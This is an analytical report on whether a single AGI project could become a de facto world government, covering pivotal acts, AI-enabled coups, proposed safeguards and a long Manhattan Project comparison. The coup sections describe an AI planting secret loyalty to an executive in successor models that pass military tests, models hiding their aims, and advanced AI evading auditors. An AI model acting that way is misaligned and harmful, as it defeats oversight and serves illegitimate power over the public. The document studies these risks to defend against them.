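If a project keeps its lead, solves alignment and builds a superintelligence that does what its makers want, those makers might have more power than any government has ever had. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that such a project could become a de facto world government, ruling without any law or treaty behind it. This could happen even if nobody in the project planned it.

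Somebody has to decide whose orders an aligned AGI obeys, including when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own board. The board would then control the AGI and, through it, the more advanced systems the AGI helps to build. If an intelligence explosion follows, those systems could soon be far ahead of anyone else's.

The project could use its superintelligent systems to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy. It could quickly build an army, or disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It might not need force if it could outmanoeuvre other governments, and it could stop them from building their own superintelligence. By then the project would be deciding what happened to the world, even if it chose to give the power away, for example by publishing the weights or handing them to political leaders.

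Any of these steps could fail. Rivals might catch up, or the economic effects might arrive slowly enough for existing governments to adjust. A project that still bought its chips and electricity from others would also be easier to stop. Forethought doesn't know how fast, long or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and its conclusions about governance are tentative.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely to get this far, because the company's own government can watch it and take it over. Foreign governments could pressure a national project by threatening war, or by withholding chip-making equipment until they got the model weights. An international consortium would be harder to pressure, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer adversaries outside. Forethought nevertheless prefers a consortium of democracies, because the other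 members could resist one that turned authoritarian.

Forethought defends leaving most countries out partly with a calculation. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from there to all of humanity adds only one or two more. This is a good argument against dictatorship, but it gives the billions of people left out little reason to accept the result. Forethought recognises that their governments might steal the weights, neglect safety or attack, so it wants the excluded countries to have benefits and guarantees like those in MacAskill's treaty.

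### Pivotal acts

Some people think the first team to build AGI would have to use this kind of power deliberately to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that stops others from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that a pivotal act is necessary because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, a team that built a safe AGI and left everyone else alone would only postpone the disaster. A team that believed this might feel obliged to act even if doing so were illegal.

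Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train AI, by sending out tiny machines to find them. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to show roughly how much power such an act takes. He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop everybody else. The team would therefore have to run a system that could kill everyone and rely on having designed it not to. He would accept an AGI that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, most of whom would never have been asked, because he thinks the alternative is that everyone dies.

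Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that an unsafe project probably will if the world lets such projects continue. But he doesn't think this means the first careful team should shut the others down by hacking them, destroying their hardware or threatening them.

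Such a team would have to hire people willing to treat the outside world as an enemy, and other institutions wouldn't want to work with it. As it grew, colleagues who no longer knew each other well would start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Staff who left would tell competitors about the plan. Those competitors would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would hurry to finish first. Once the team had its AGI, it would feel pressure to use the system before anyone could intervene.

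Critch also doubts that the team would have to act alone. Well before AGI, it would probably develop AI with other surprising abilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help to regulate AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he imagines a worldwide network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on everybody, but a "pivotal process" if many companies and states each built or installed part of it. He thinks the process would be both safer and easier.

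Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. Other supporters doubted that governments would act on a warning. One suggested first trying to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, which ought to be much easier.

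The fullest reply, in a comment on Critch's second post, distinguishes a project unlikely to cause a disaster from one unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a careful AI project that waits for permission might do no damage itself but leave time for a careless one to destroy the world. The commenter also opposed making pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because if one turned out to be necessary, people would have to improvise it at the last minute instead of using a plan they had debated for years.

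Much of this disagreement depends on how likely disaster is if nobody attempts a pivotal act. Another commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5 per cent. Someone nearly certain of extinction otherwise might still take those odds, but anyone more hopeful would find them terrible. Critch's warning about races is plausible but hard to test. In 2022 he was relieved that the leading companies didn't seem to have plans for pivotal acts, and they have raced each other anyway. A small team might also lose control of its pivotal act, since the nearest government could seize the AGI as soon as it realised what had happened.

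### The One Ring

Owen Cotton-Barratt objects even to a project that has good intentions and no plan to attack anyone. He compares a single successful AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enough power to rule the world and corrupts whoever uses it. He calls his argument deliberately one-sided and concedes that such a project may be inevitable or the best option available.

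Part of his objection is that taking so much power is wrong in itself. People can legitimately gain influence by persuading others to share their values or by selling them things they want. A project that suddenly became able to overrule every person and country would have skipped all this, and everyone else would live at its mercy. He compares them to a slave with a kind master, who is still a slave, an example he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on freedom.

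He also thinks that great power makes people worse. Most of us behave decently partly because we depend on others of roughly equal power, who would object if we didn't. A person or organisation that no longer needs anybody escapes this pressure. Powerful organisations also attract people who want to take them over. He worries that leaders might do terrible things and tell themselves it was safer that way.

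Someone who expects every alternative to end in extinction could agree with all of this and still want the project. Cotton-Barratt would have more faith in their decision if they openly acknowledged what was wrong with it.

### Workers who don't refuse

Rulers have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay an order or leak it, and workers can strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, explains how AI could remove this check. Once AI systems can do these jobs, a leader can use systems that obey only the leader in place of people who might refuse. The leader wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

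The process could begin inside the AI project. Suppose a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that it has trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity. The chief executive then tells the AI to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That may not be illegal, so the AI does it. The new model appears to serve its users but works for him, and it passes the same loyalty to the models it helps design. Several generations later, the army buys drones that run on one of them. It tests them carefully, but the chief executive introduced the loyalty years earlier, and the drones can pass the tests without revealing it.

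In another of their scenarios, the head of a centralised American project fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he makes all future systems loyal to himself. Eventually he orders combat robots to surround the White House. He probably thinks throughout that he is preventing something worse, which is the kind of self-deception Cotton-Barratt fears.

These scenarios assume much more capable AI than existed in 2025 and, in most cases, armed forces that rely heavily on it. Researchers have already trained models that hide their real aims until they have a chance to act on them. But in 2025, doing this to a prominent model would have taken a lot of technical work, and somebody would probably have noticed. AI has since taken over more of that work. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic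 chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People can still decide what code to write and review the result, but fewer of them need to handle each change.

Davidson and colleagues think a single project would make a coup more likely. Nobody outside it would understand its systems well enough to check them, and no equally capable AI from another developer could monitor them. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty in its systems could affect everything they used. Davidson and colleagues recommend against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, such as racing and the theft of model weights.

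### Would many powers be safer?

Having many AI developers makes it harder for one person to gain overwhelming power, but it gives more people the means to do harm. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* describes how a small group could attack important digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise as the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, spread to other companies and eventually to open models. The group could seize power without overwhelming force if it caused enough disruption at the right moment.

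Independent powers may also be unable to keep an agreement that would protect them all, which is why Bostrom takes a singleton seriously. For the agreement to last, each power has to prefer keeping it or fear how the others would respond to cheating. Neither condition would hold if a state could secretly train a dangerous AI and win before anyone responded. Yudkowsky raised the same problem when he asked Critch who would control the devices. A ban on dangerous AI needs someone strong enough to enforce it, and they could also abuse that power.

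There are options between one owner and general release. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing access to the most dangerous abilities with several vetted bodies, such as government safety institutes, auditors and representatives of different parties, and having more than one of them monitor how the others use the AI. This would reduce the danger of a coup without giving terrorists the same tools, but only if those bodies remain independent of each other.

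### Five safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to require several keyholders to approve anything dangerous. Their approval might be needed to access models without guardrails (the training and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful requests) or to give orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. This can stop a lone insider. If three keyholders each had a 10 per cent chance of approving an illegitimate order and decided independently, all three would approve it only one time in a thousand. But if they all owed their jobs to the same leader, or trusted the same AI adviser, they would tend to approve the same orders, and the extra keyholders would add little protection. Technical staff also frequently fine-tune models (train them a little further), which could remove the guardrails without any keyholder's approval.

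Outside auditors could search for secret loyalties, but they would need to examine the model's internals, its training data, and preferably the training code and its full change history. A project could defeat them by withholding records, or by having AI so advanced that it could hide a loyalty from their weaker tools. The project could use its own AI as an auditor, but that AI might share the loyalty. An easier check is to take a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store copies of it in several places. If someone alters the model later, the fingerprint will no longer match, but this check can't detect a loyalty that was already there when training ended.

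Published rules for the AI's conduct, often called a model spec, let outsiders see whom it is supposed to obey. A president who wanted AI to put his orders above the law would have to change the rules publicly or break them. But it is hard to write rules for the most important cases. If a president and a court disagree about what is legal, the AI may have to take a side, and the rules may not specify which. Steps towards a coup can also look like ordinary lobbying when seen in a single conversation. A developer could also publish good rules but train the model to follow different ones. If the rules are part of a contract with a private supplier, the government cannot change them alone, which is an argument against full nationalisation.

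Another proposal separates the body that trains the models from the companies that sell them. A central project would train the basic models, test their safety and develop AI for its own research. More than five companies would adapt the models, build products and sell access. The central project couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its profits for political lobbying. Only it could train larger models, so the companies wouldn't race to do so. But its staff could still misuse a model before any company received it, and a loyalty planted in the basic model might survive in all the companies' products. Cotton-Barratt considers a similar arrangement and would want careful oversight of whoever decides which companies get access.

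Sharing control between states protects against a government that has captured all the safeguards at home. Other members could refuse their approval or, if the project had divided the model weights among them, withhold their part. Forethought also proposes fixing each country's votes, so that none could gain power by creating digital citizens, and requiring the members to renegotiate the arrangement after some years. One member could still seize computers on its own territory. Renegotiation might also fail, because the project's leaders might by then be too powerful for anyone to force them to give anything up. Even if the members restrained each other perfectly, they could agree to dominate everyone else.

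A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues still expect them to help, because they think many people would seize power if they got an easy chance but wouldn't work hard to create one. Powerful people also have a reason to agree to safeguards now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to stage a coup.

### The dispute of November 2026

The safeguards also assume that people want to keep making the important decisions, and in November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about how many of those decisions to hand over. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. People who hold this view often argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers,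 it makes sense for people to drive less. Mills also described an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and quoted Amodei saying that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of AI, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported Amodei's reply that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals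 of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The Straits Times noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

The leaders' stated positions are fairly close, since they all oppose letting AI govern. In a lecture the month before, Dean Ball of OpenAI had described a more passive attitude in the industry, a "silent consensus" that AI would take increasing control of companies and governments, "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his audience to reject that consensus.

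Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but a government's work consists largely of tasks. If officials automated them one at a time, each step might be sensible, but eventually few people would be left who could refuse an order. Amodei named one task that people should keep supervising closely, building the next generation of AI, and the chief executive in Davidson's scenario automates that task first.

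## How the Manhattan Project was organised and how AI development differs

The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima less than three years later. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, describes how the army took over from scientists who had been studying uranium on small government grants since 1940. Colonel Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, took command in September. Within two days he had moved to acquire a site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority for materials. In December, President Roosevelt approved full-scale factories, although the scientists had so far produced only tiny samples of what the factories were meant to make.

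Groves ran the whole project. Under him, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the laboratory on a remote mesa in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Los Alamos is the part of the project that most resembles a secluded AI centre, but it accounted for very little of the money or the workforce.

### A small laboratory and two huge factories

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to separate atoms whose weights differ by about 1 per cent. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, turned ordinary uranium into plutonium. The costs below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, and the populations from the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

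| Site | Work | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share of total | Population in 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Separating uranium-235 | $1,188 million | 63% | 75,000 |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% | 15,000 in Richland, its main town |
| Los Alamos | Designing and assembling the bombs | $74 million | 4% | 6,000 |

Raw materials, university research, administration and some smaller plants made up the rest of the $1.9 billion.

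The workforce was just as unevenly distributed. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the project's personnel records, which show a peak of 125,310 employees in June 1944. Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand at most, or under 2 per cent. The construction crews at Hanford lost about a fifth of their workers every month to illness, better jobs or dislike of the conditions. Wellerstein estimates that turnover across the project brought the total who had worked on the bomb by the end of the war to about 485,000, roughly one American in 250. Most of them did not know what they were making, so they could leave without taking the secret with them.

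Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) suggests several reasons why people nevertheless remember the bomb as a scientific achievement. One is that stories about brilliant physicists are more fun than stories about large buildings. Another is that the government released the physics early, since scientists elsewhere already knew most of it, but kept the chemistry and engineering secret.

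Scientists at Los Alamos designed the bomb, and plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford produced the enriched uranium and plutonium for it. The early plans for a dozen AI researchers to build safe superintelligence resemble Los Alamos without those plants, whose nearest equivalent today is the data centre.

### Several routes at once

Groves had one aim, to build a bomb the army could use before the war ended, and he expected scientists to drop any interesting question that didn't serve it. When physicists in Chicago couldn't settle on a reactor design, he gave them a week and told them that a wrong decision was better than none.

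The project could survive wrong decisions because it rarely depended on a single method. In May 1942 a committee of scientists had compared four ways of producing bomb material and couldn't tell which was best, so it recommended pursuing them all. By November the centrifuge had failed too many trials and Groves's superiors cancelled it. The other three went straight to full-scale construction without a pilot plant. The project also built heavy-water plants for $27 million in case graphite didn't work in the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the project never used the heavy water on a large scale.

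Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, explains why it made sense to pursue both uranium and plutonium. Scientists knew a fair amount about uranium-235 but found it very hard to separate. Plutonium was easier to separate by chemistry, but they knew almost nothing about how it would behave. An unexpected problem with one material was therefore unlikely to ruin the other.

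Groves could also take materials from almost anyone. Copper was scarce, so the army borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets at Oak Ridge. DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar.

This haste caused many breakdowns. The first magnets at Oak Ridge shorted out because of rust and sediment in their cooling oil, and Groves had to shut that section down in December 1943. DuPont was more cautious, and some scientists complained when it gave the first large Hanford reactor many more fuel tubes than their calculations required. In September 1944 the reactor ran for a few hours and then gradually lost power because xenon, one of its waste products, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The engineers overcame the problem by loading uranium into the extra tubes. DuPont's caution saved the project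 months, which gives some support to people who want AI developers to leave themselves a margin for error.

Methods that had begun as rivals also proved useful together. By the spring of 1944 neither of the uranium plants was producing enough. Oppenheimer pointed Groves to Philip Abelson, a physicist who was working for the Navy on a method called thermal diffusion. The project's leaders had dismissed this method as too slow, and Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb programme. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants did much better when they started with slightly enriched uranium. Groves ordered 21 copies of Abelson's plant, and by 1945 uranium was passing through all three processes in turn.

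Lenfle uses this episode to argue that managers should be ready to combine approaches or add new ones, as well as choose between them. The episode also complicates the case for a single project. The central planners had rejected a method they later needed, and it was available only because someone outside their control had kept working on it.

### Open discussion behind a fence

The army wanted compartmentalisation, in which workers learn only what their own task requires. As a compromise, Oppenheimer proposed cutting the laboratory off from the outside world but letting the scientists inside talk freely. Some of the physicists he wanted to hire refused to work as army officers, because they thought a chain of command was a bad way to settle scientific questions. Groves promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and the army never militarised it.

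The best-known result was a weekly colloquium, where scientists heard about each other's problems. Ben Diven, who worked at Los Alamos, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that Oppenheimer insisted people could discuss everything there. But according to an account of the laboratory's security from OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, Groves objected to the meetings, and he and Oppenheimer agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed to know them. He thought the colloquium mattered mainly for morale. It is hard to say how much faster it made the work, because there was no similar laboratory without a colloquium to compare with Los Alamos.

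### The switch to implosion

The hardest test of these methods came in 1944. A nuclear explosion requires a critical mass, which is enough material in a compact enough shape for a chain reaction to sustain itself. The obvious way to create one was to use a gun to fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. Los Alamos concentrated on a plutonium gun because it would work with uranium after minor changes. As a backup, a small group under Seth Neddermeyer studied implosion, which uses explosives on all sides to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it becomes critical.

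The gun had to join the two pieces quickly, because the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect if a stray neutron started the reaction before they had fully met. The first plutonium samples, which came from a particle accelerator, gave off few enough neutrons for a gun to work. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor, where plutonium is exposed to neutrons for longer. Some of it absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which often splits on its own. Atoms in the new samples split this way five times as often as those in the old ones. The scientists repeated their measurements until July and got the same result.

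On 17 July the project gave up on the plutonium gun. This left it without a bomb design for plutonium, and it did not have enough uranium for the uranium gun.

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within two weeks. He created one division to design an implosion bomb and another to develop its explosives, and moved most of the staff to this work. Because the measurements were so new, he also made sure that, for the next month, the laboratory could return to the gun design with a delay of no more than a month.

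The inward push had to be almost perfectly even, or the plutonium would squirt out to one side, and nobody had done anything like it before. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested that a much faster implosion would be more even and need less plutonium. Los Alamos worked on the shaped explosives, the detonators and the source of the first neutrons at the same time, and fixed the design in early 1945. On 16 July, a day short of a year after the gun was cancelled, the test bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Los Alamos had expected about 5,000 tons a few months earlier.

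The switch from the gun design to implosion succeeded partly because a backup team already existed, and partly because the evidence against the gun was conclusive. The scientists could measure how often plutonium atoms split spontaneously and calculate that no gun would bring the plutonium together fast enough. AI researchers may similarly find that a safety method that worked on a small model fails on a large one, but they have no measurement as decisive as this.

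### How well the analogy fits

| Feature of the Manhattan Project | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Shared? |
|---|---|---|
| Known theory: physicists understood fission in principle | Developers know how to make models more capable, but not why a model acts as it does | Partly |
| A clear test: the bomb explodes or it doesn't | Many tests of ability, none that proves alignment | Only for ability |
| A scarce physical input: uranium-235 and plutonium | Advanced chips and electricity | Yes, for training |
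| One customer: the US government | Businesses, governments and the public | No |
| No commercial market | Large sales and eager investors | No |
| Concentrated talent: many leading physicists in one programme | Leading researchers in a few competing companies | Partly |
| A product that stays under its maker's control | Public access to most models, and downloadable weights for some | No |

The Manhattan Project's physicists also faced a lot of uncertainty. Their estimates of how much material a bomb needed were uncertain by a factor of ten, and Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. DuPont thought success by 1945 unlikely. But the uncertainty was mostly about amounts and engineering, and experiments could reduce it. Alignment researchers, by contrast, still disagree about what a solution would look like.

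The need for scarce material also made a stolen bomb design harder to use than a stolen AI model. Every bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, so a spy with the complete design still needed factories to produce the material. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people. Someone who copies a trained model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

The lack of a market for atomic bombs made it easier to create a single project. No company would have built Hanford for profit, so the government didn't have to shut down competitors or compensate their shareholders. DuPont promised to leave the bomb business after the war and gave the government its patents. An AI company that made the same promise would give up its main source of income. Its researchers might also refuse to move to a government site, or leave to start a rival, unless they felt something like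 the fear of Hitler that brought many physicists to Los Alamos.

A secluded project could restore some of these features by refusing to sell anything, keeping its weights in a guarded building and serving only a government. But it couldn't make an AI system as passive as a bomb, which does nothing until somebody sets it off. The system might work against its makers while they were still training it.

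### The money

The Manhattan Project's budget no longer looks large beside the AI industry's. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that spending on AI data centres and their equipment was about 0.8 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice the Manhattan Project's peak share and about equal to the Apollo programme's. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI, which published it, counts all computer purchases above the earlier trend as AI spending, and these may include some ordinary office computing.

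Single companies now make spending commitments on this scale. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. According to the monthly accounts posted under Wellerstein's article on the workforce, the Manhattan Project spent $939 million in 1944, its most expensive year, and about $1.9 billion from 1942 to 1945. A peak year corresponds to about $122 billion in today's economy, so the whole project, at roughly two peak years, corresponds to about $250 billion, less than a third of Anthropic's commitments.

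Adjusting only for inflation makes the gap much wider, because the American economy has grown so much. Wellerstein puts the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. However, Anthropic will spread its payments over years, and much of the computing will serve customers rather than research.

A government could still speed up AI development by pooling the companies' resources. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national project with Apollo-scale funding could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling alone would account for about one of those years, because it would give the largest developer four or five times as much computing power. Epoch AI assumed that the project would face no serious political obstacles, and noted that training runs of this size need months of smaller experiments first. For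 supporters who want a single project in order to go slowly, the added speed is useful only if the project keeps the lead it gains and doesn't use it up training a bigger model.

### Is AGI one big push away?

A large budget helps only once people know what to spend it on. Levin and Maas point out that the United States could have devoted 40 per cent of its GDP to nuclear weapons in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet discovered fission or divided the work into problems such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives. They use the term "runway" for the period in which a huge budget could deliver AGI within a few years. As an example of a government that thought it had reached the runway too soon, they cite the Pentagon's research agency, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 trying to build machine intelligence when the science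 was far too primitive.

In 2020 they thought AI had most likely not reached the runway, though it might have if developers could get to AGI just by making existing kinds of models larger. They also considered a world with no runway, in which a single unexpected discovery suddenly turns existing technology into AGI. A Manhattan Project would be of little use in that world, though a small team with the right idea might succeed.

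They proposed six signs by which to judge. Three of them now look strong:

- **Capital.** Progress depends heavily on things money can buy, above all chips and data centres.
- **A known return on spending.** Developers can predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power, though they are worse at predicting which new abilities will appear.
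- **The behaviour of insiders.** Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that no AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and took this as evidence that nobody had a convincing plan. Companies now spend far more than that, and governments treat their models as a matter of national security.

The other three signs are more mixed. Researchers can pursue many approaches in parallel, but most of these rely on similar neural networks and could hit the same obstacle. Feedback comes quickly from small experiments but slowly from the largest training runs. The weakest sign is the one Levin and Maas put first, an agreed list of sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI. Developers have many ideas about what their models still lack, but no list like the one Los Alamos worked through.

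The field is probably on the runway, though Levin and Maas caution that their own evidence is fallible because investors and governments can all be wrong together. They described a sprint as effectively beyond the means of private companies and possible only for a few rich states, and did not foresee that several companies would attempt one in public, as they are now doing. A state that joined them would surprise nobody, because it would be taking over a race already under way.

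The six signs measure how close developers are to AGI. They give a different result when applied to alignment, because researchers have not agreed on a list of its sub-problems and do not know how much progress more spending would bring. The leader of a project with Groves's budget and powers could therefore be fairly confident of making AI more capable, but much less confident of making it safe.

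## Secrecy, mistaken rivals and the scientists' loss of control in the Manhattan Project

Supporters of a secret AI project expect it to keep its secrets, to be in a race that really exists, and to leave careful people in charge of the result. The Manhattan Project offers evidence on all three. One case can't show how often secret projects go wrong, but this one had wartime censorship, remote guarded sites and first claim on scarce materials, so a project with fewer powers shouldn't count on succeeding where it failed. The Manhattan Project's successes are weaker evidence, since a later project may lack the same advantages.

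### The spies at Los Alamos

By the end of 1944, at least three people at Los Alamos were helping the Soviet Union. Groves's security staff listened to telephone calls and read the mail there, but they never caught a spy at the laboratory, as Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015). The officials who wrote the project's internal history in 1944 believed that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out, according to *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014).

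The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled the Nazis and came to Los Alamos with a British team. He told the Soviets about the spontaneous fission that had ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that this was entirely new to Soviet scientists, because they had no plutonium to measure. Fuchs also gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb.

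Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was the youngest scientist in the laboratory. In October 1944 he visited the Communist Party's office in New York. He eventually met a writer for a Soviet newspaper and gave him a report on the Los Alamos scientists and the basic science of implosion, according to the Nuclear Museum. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that Hall's secrets reached the Soviets before Fuchs's. The third spy, David Greenglass, was an army machinist who passed on sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosives. Los Alamos National Laboratory now counts a fourth, the army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019.

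Fuchs and Hall acted mainly from political conviction. Fuchs thought nuclear science was too important for one side to own, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*. He later described keeping his mind in two compartments, one for his friendships and one for his spying. Hall said in old age that he had worried about the balance of power. Wellerstein is a little suspicious of this explanation and thinks Hall's ego as a brilliant 19-year-old also played a part. The courier Harry Gold, who carried documents from Fuchs and Greenglass to Soviet officers, mostly wanted people to like him. After his arrest, he told the FBI agents everything because he wanted them to like him too.

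A single project that intends to stay ahead of everyone else gives idealistic employees the same reason to leak that Fuchs had. Screening for debts or blackmail wouldn't find them. Oppenheimer's policy of free discussion among scientists probably made spying easier for Fuchs and Hall, though it may also have helped the scientists build the bomb.

Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and served nine years of a 14-year sentence. The FBI learned about Hall soon afterwards, but the government never charged him. He admitted nothing, and according to OSTI, the government didn't want to reveal in court that it had been decoding Soviet messages.

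Some of the secrets had leaked before the army was involved. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London obtained a British report that said a uranium bomb was feasible and might take two or three years. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, suspected a trap, and the Soviet government did not act on the report. The following year the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb.

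### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) quotes Flerov telling its author that the spies had saved "one or two years at most". History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. In the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes gives espionage more credit, saying it let the Soviets avoid the Americans' dead ends and finish much faster and more cheaply, though they would have built a bomb eventually. A book review published by the CIA goes further and calls the 1949 test the direct result of infiltrating the project.

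These judgements partly reflect who is making them. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the credit, and the scientists angrily published secret records to show what they had done themselves. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to estimate because the Soviets didn't fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work. If the estimate of six months to two years is about right, they would have tested a bomb between early 1950 and the summer of 1951 without that information. In 1946 the CIA's predecessor had predicted that they might have one between 1950 and 1953.

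Holloway's account suggests why a complete bomb design didn't save the Soviets more time. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders didn't know where they would get their uranium. A Soviet team searching Germany had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, reckoned that this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Engineers later had to shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year. The stolen design was useful mainly because it was safe to copy. A story went around among the scientists that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, with execution for some and ten or twenty years in prison for others. Holloway doubts the list existed but thinks the story shows how much the scientists believed they personally had at stake.

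Secrecy also slowed the Soviet project's use of stolen information. According to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings, which led them to admire his intuition, and let them do the research.

Soviet leaders were well informed about the American project by the summer of 1945 but still felt no urgency. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. The attack probably did more to speed up the Soviet project than any stolen document, and a secluded AI project could similarly speed up its rivals the first time it used its system openly.

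### The secret that held

The Manhattan Project's secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany, and it seems to have worked there. After the war, the British held ten German nuclear scientists in a country house called Farm Hall and secretly recorded their conversations. Wellerstein (2013) examines the transcripts in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. Some of the others said very little, so the transcripts don't prove that nobody in Germany knew about the project.

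Better evidence comes from early 1945, when German intelligence radioed questions to an agent in the United States without realising that the FBI controlled his station. The Germans asked where the Americans were making heavy water and how they protected themselves from radiation. They evidently didn't know that huge reactors were already running at Hanford with graphite instead of heavy water. The historian Stan Norris adds in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves had also used captured agents to mislead Berlin. Groves sent a message naming a few unimportant people at universities, because he thought the Germans would find a tiny programme easier to believe in than none.

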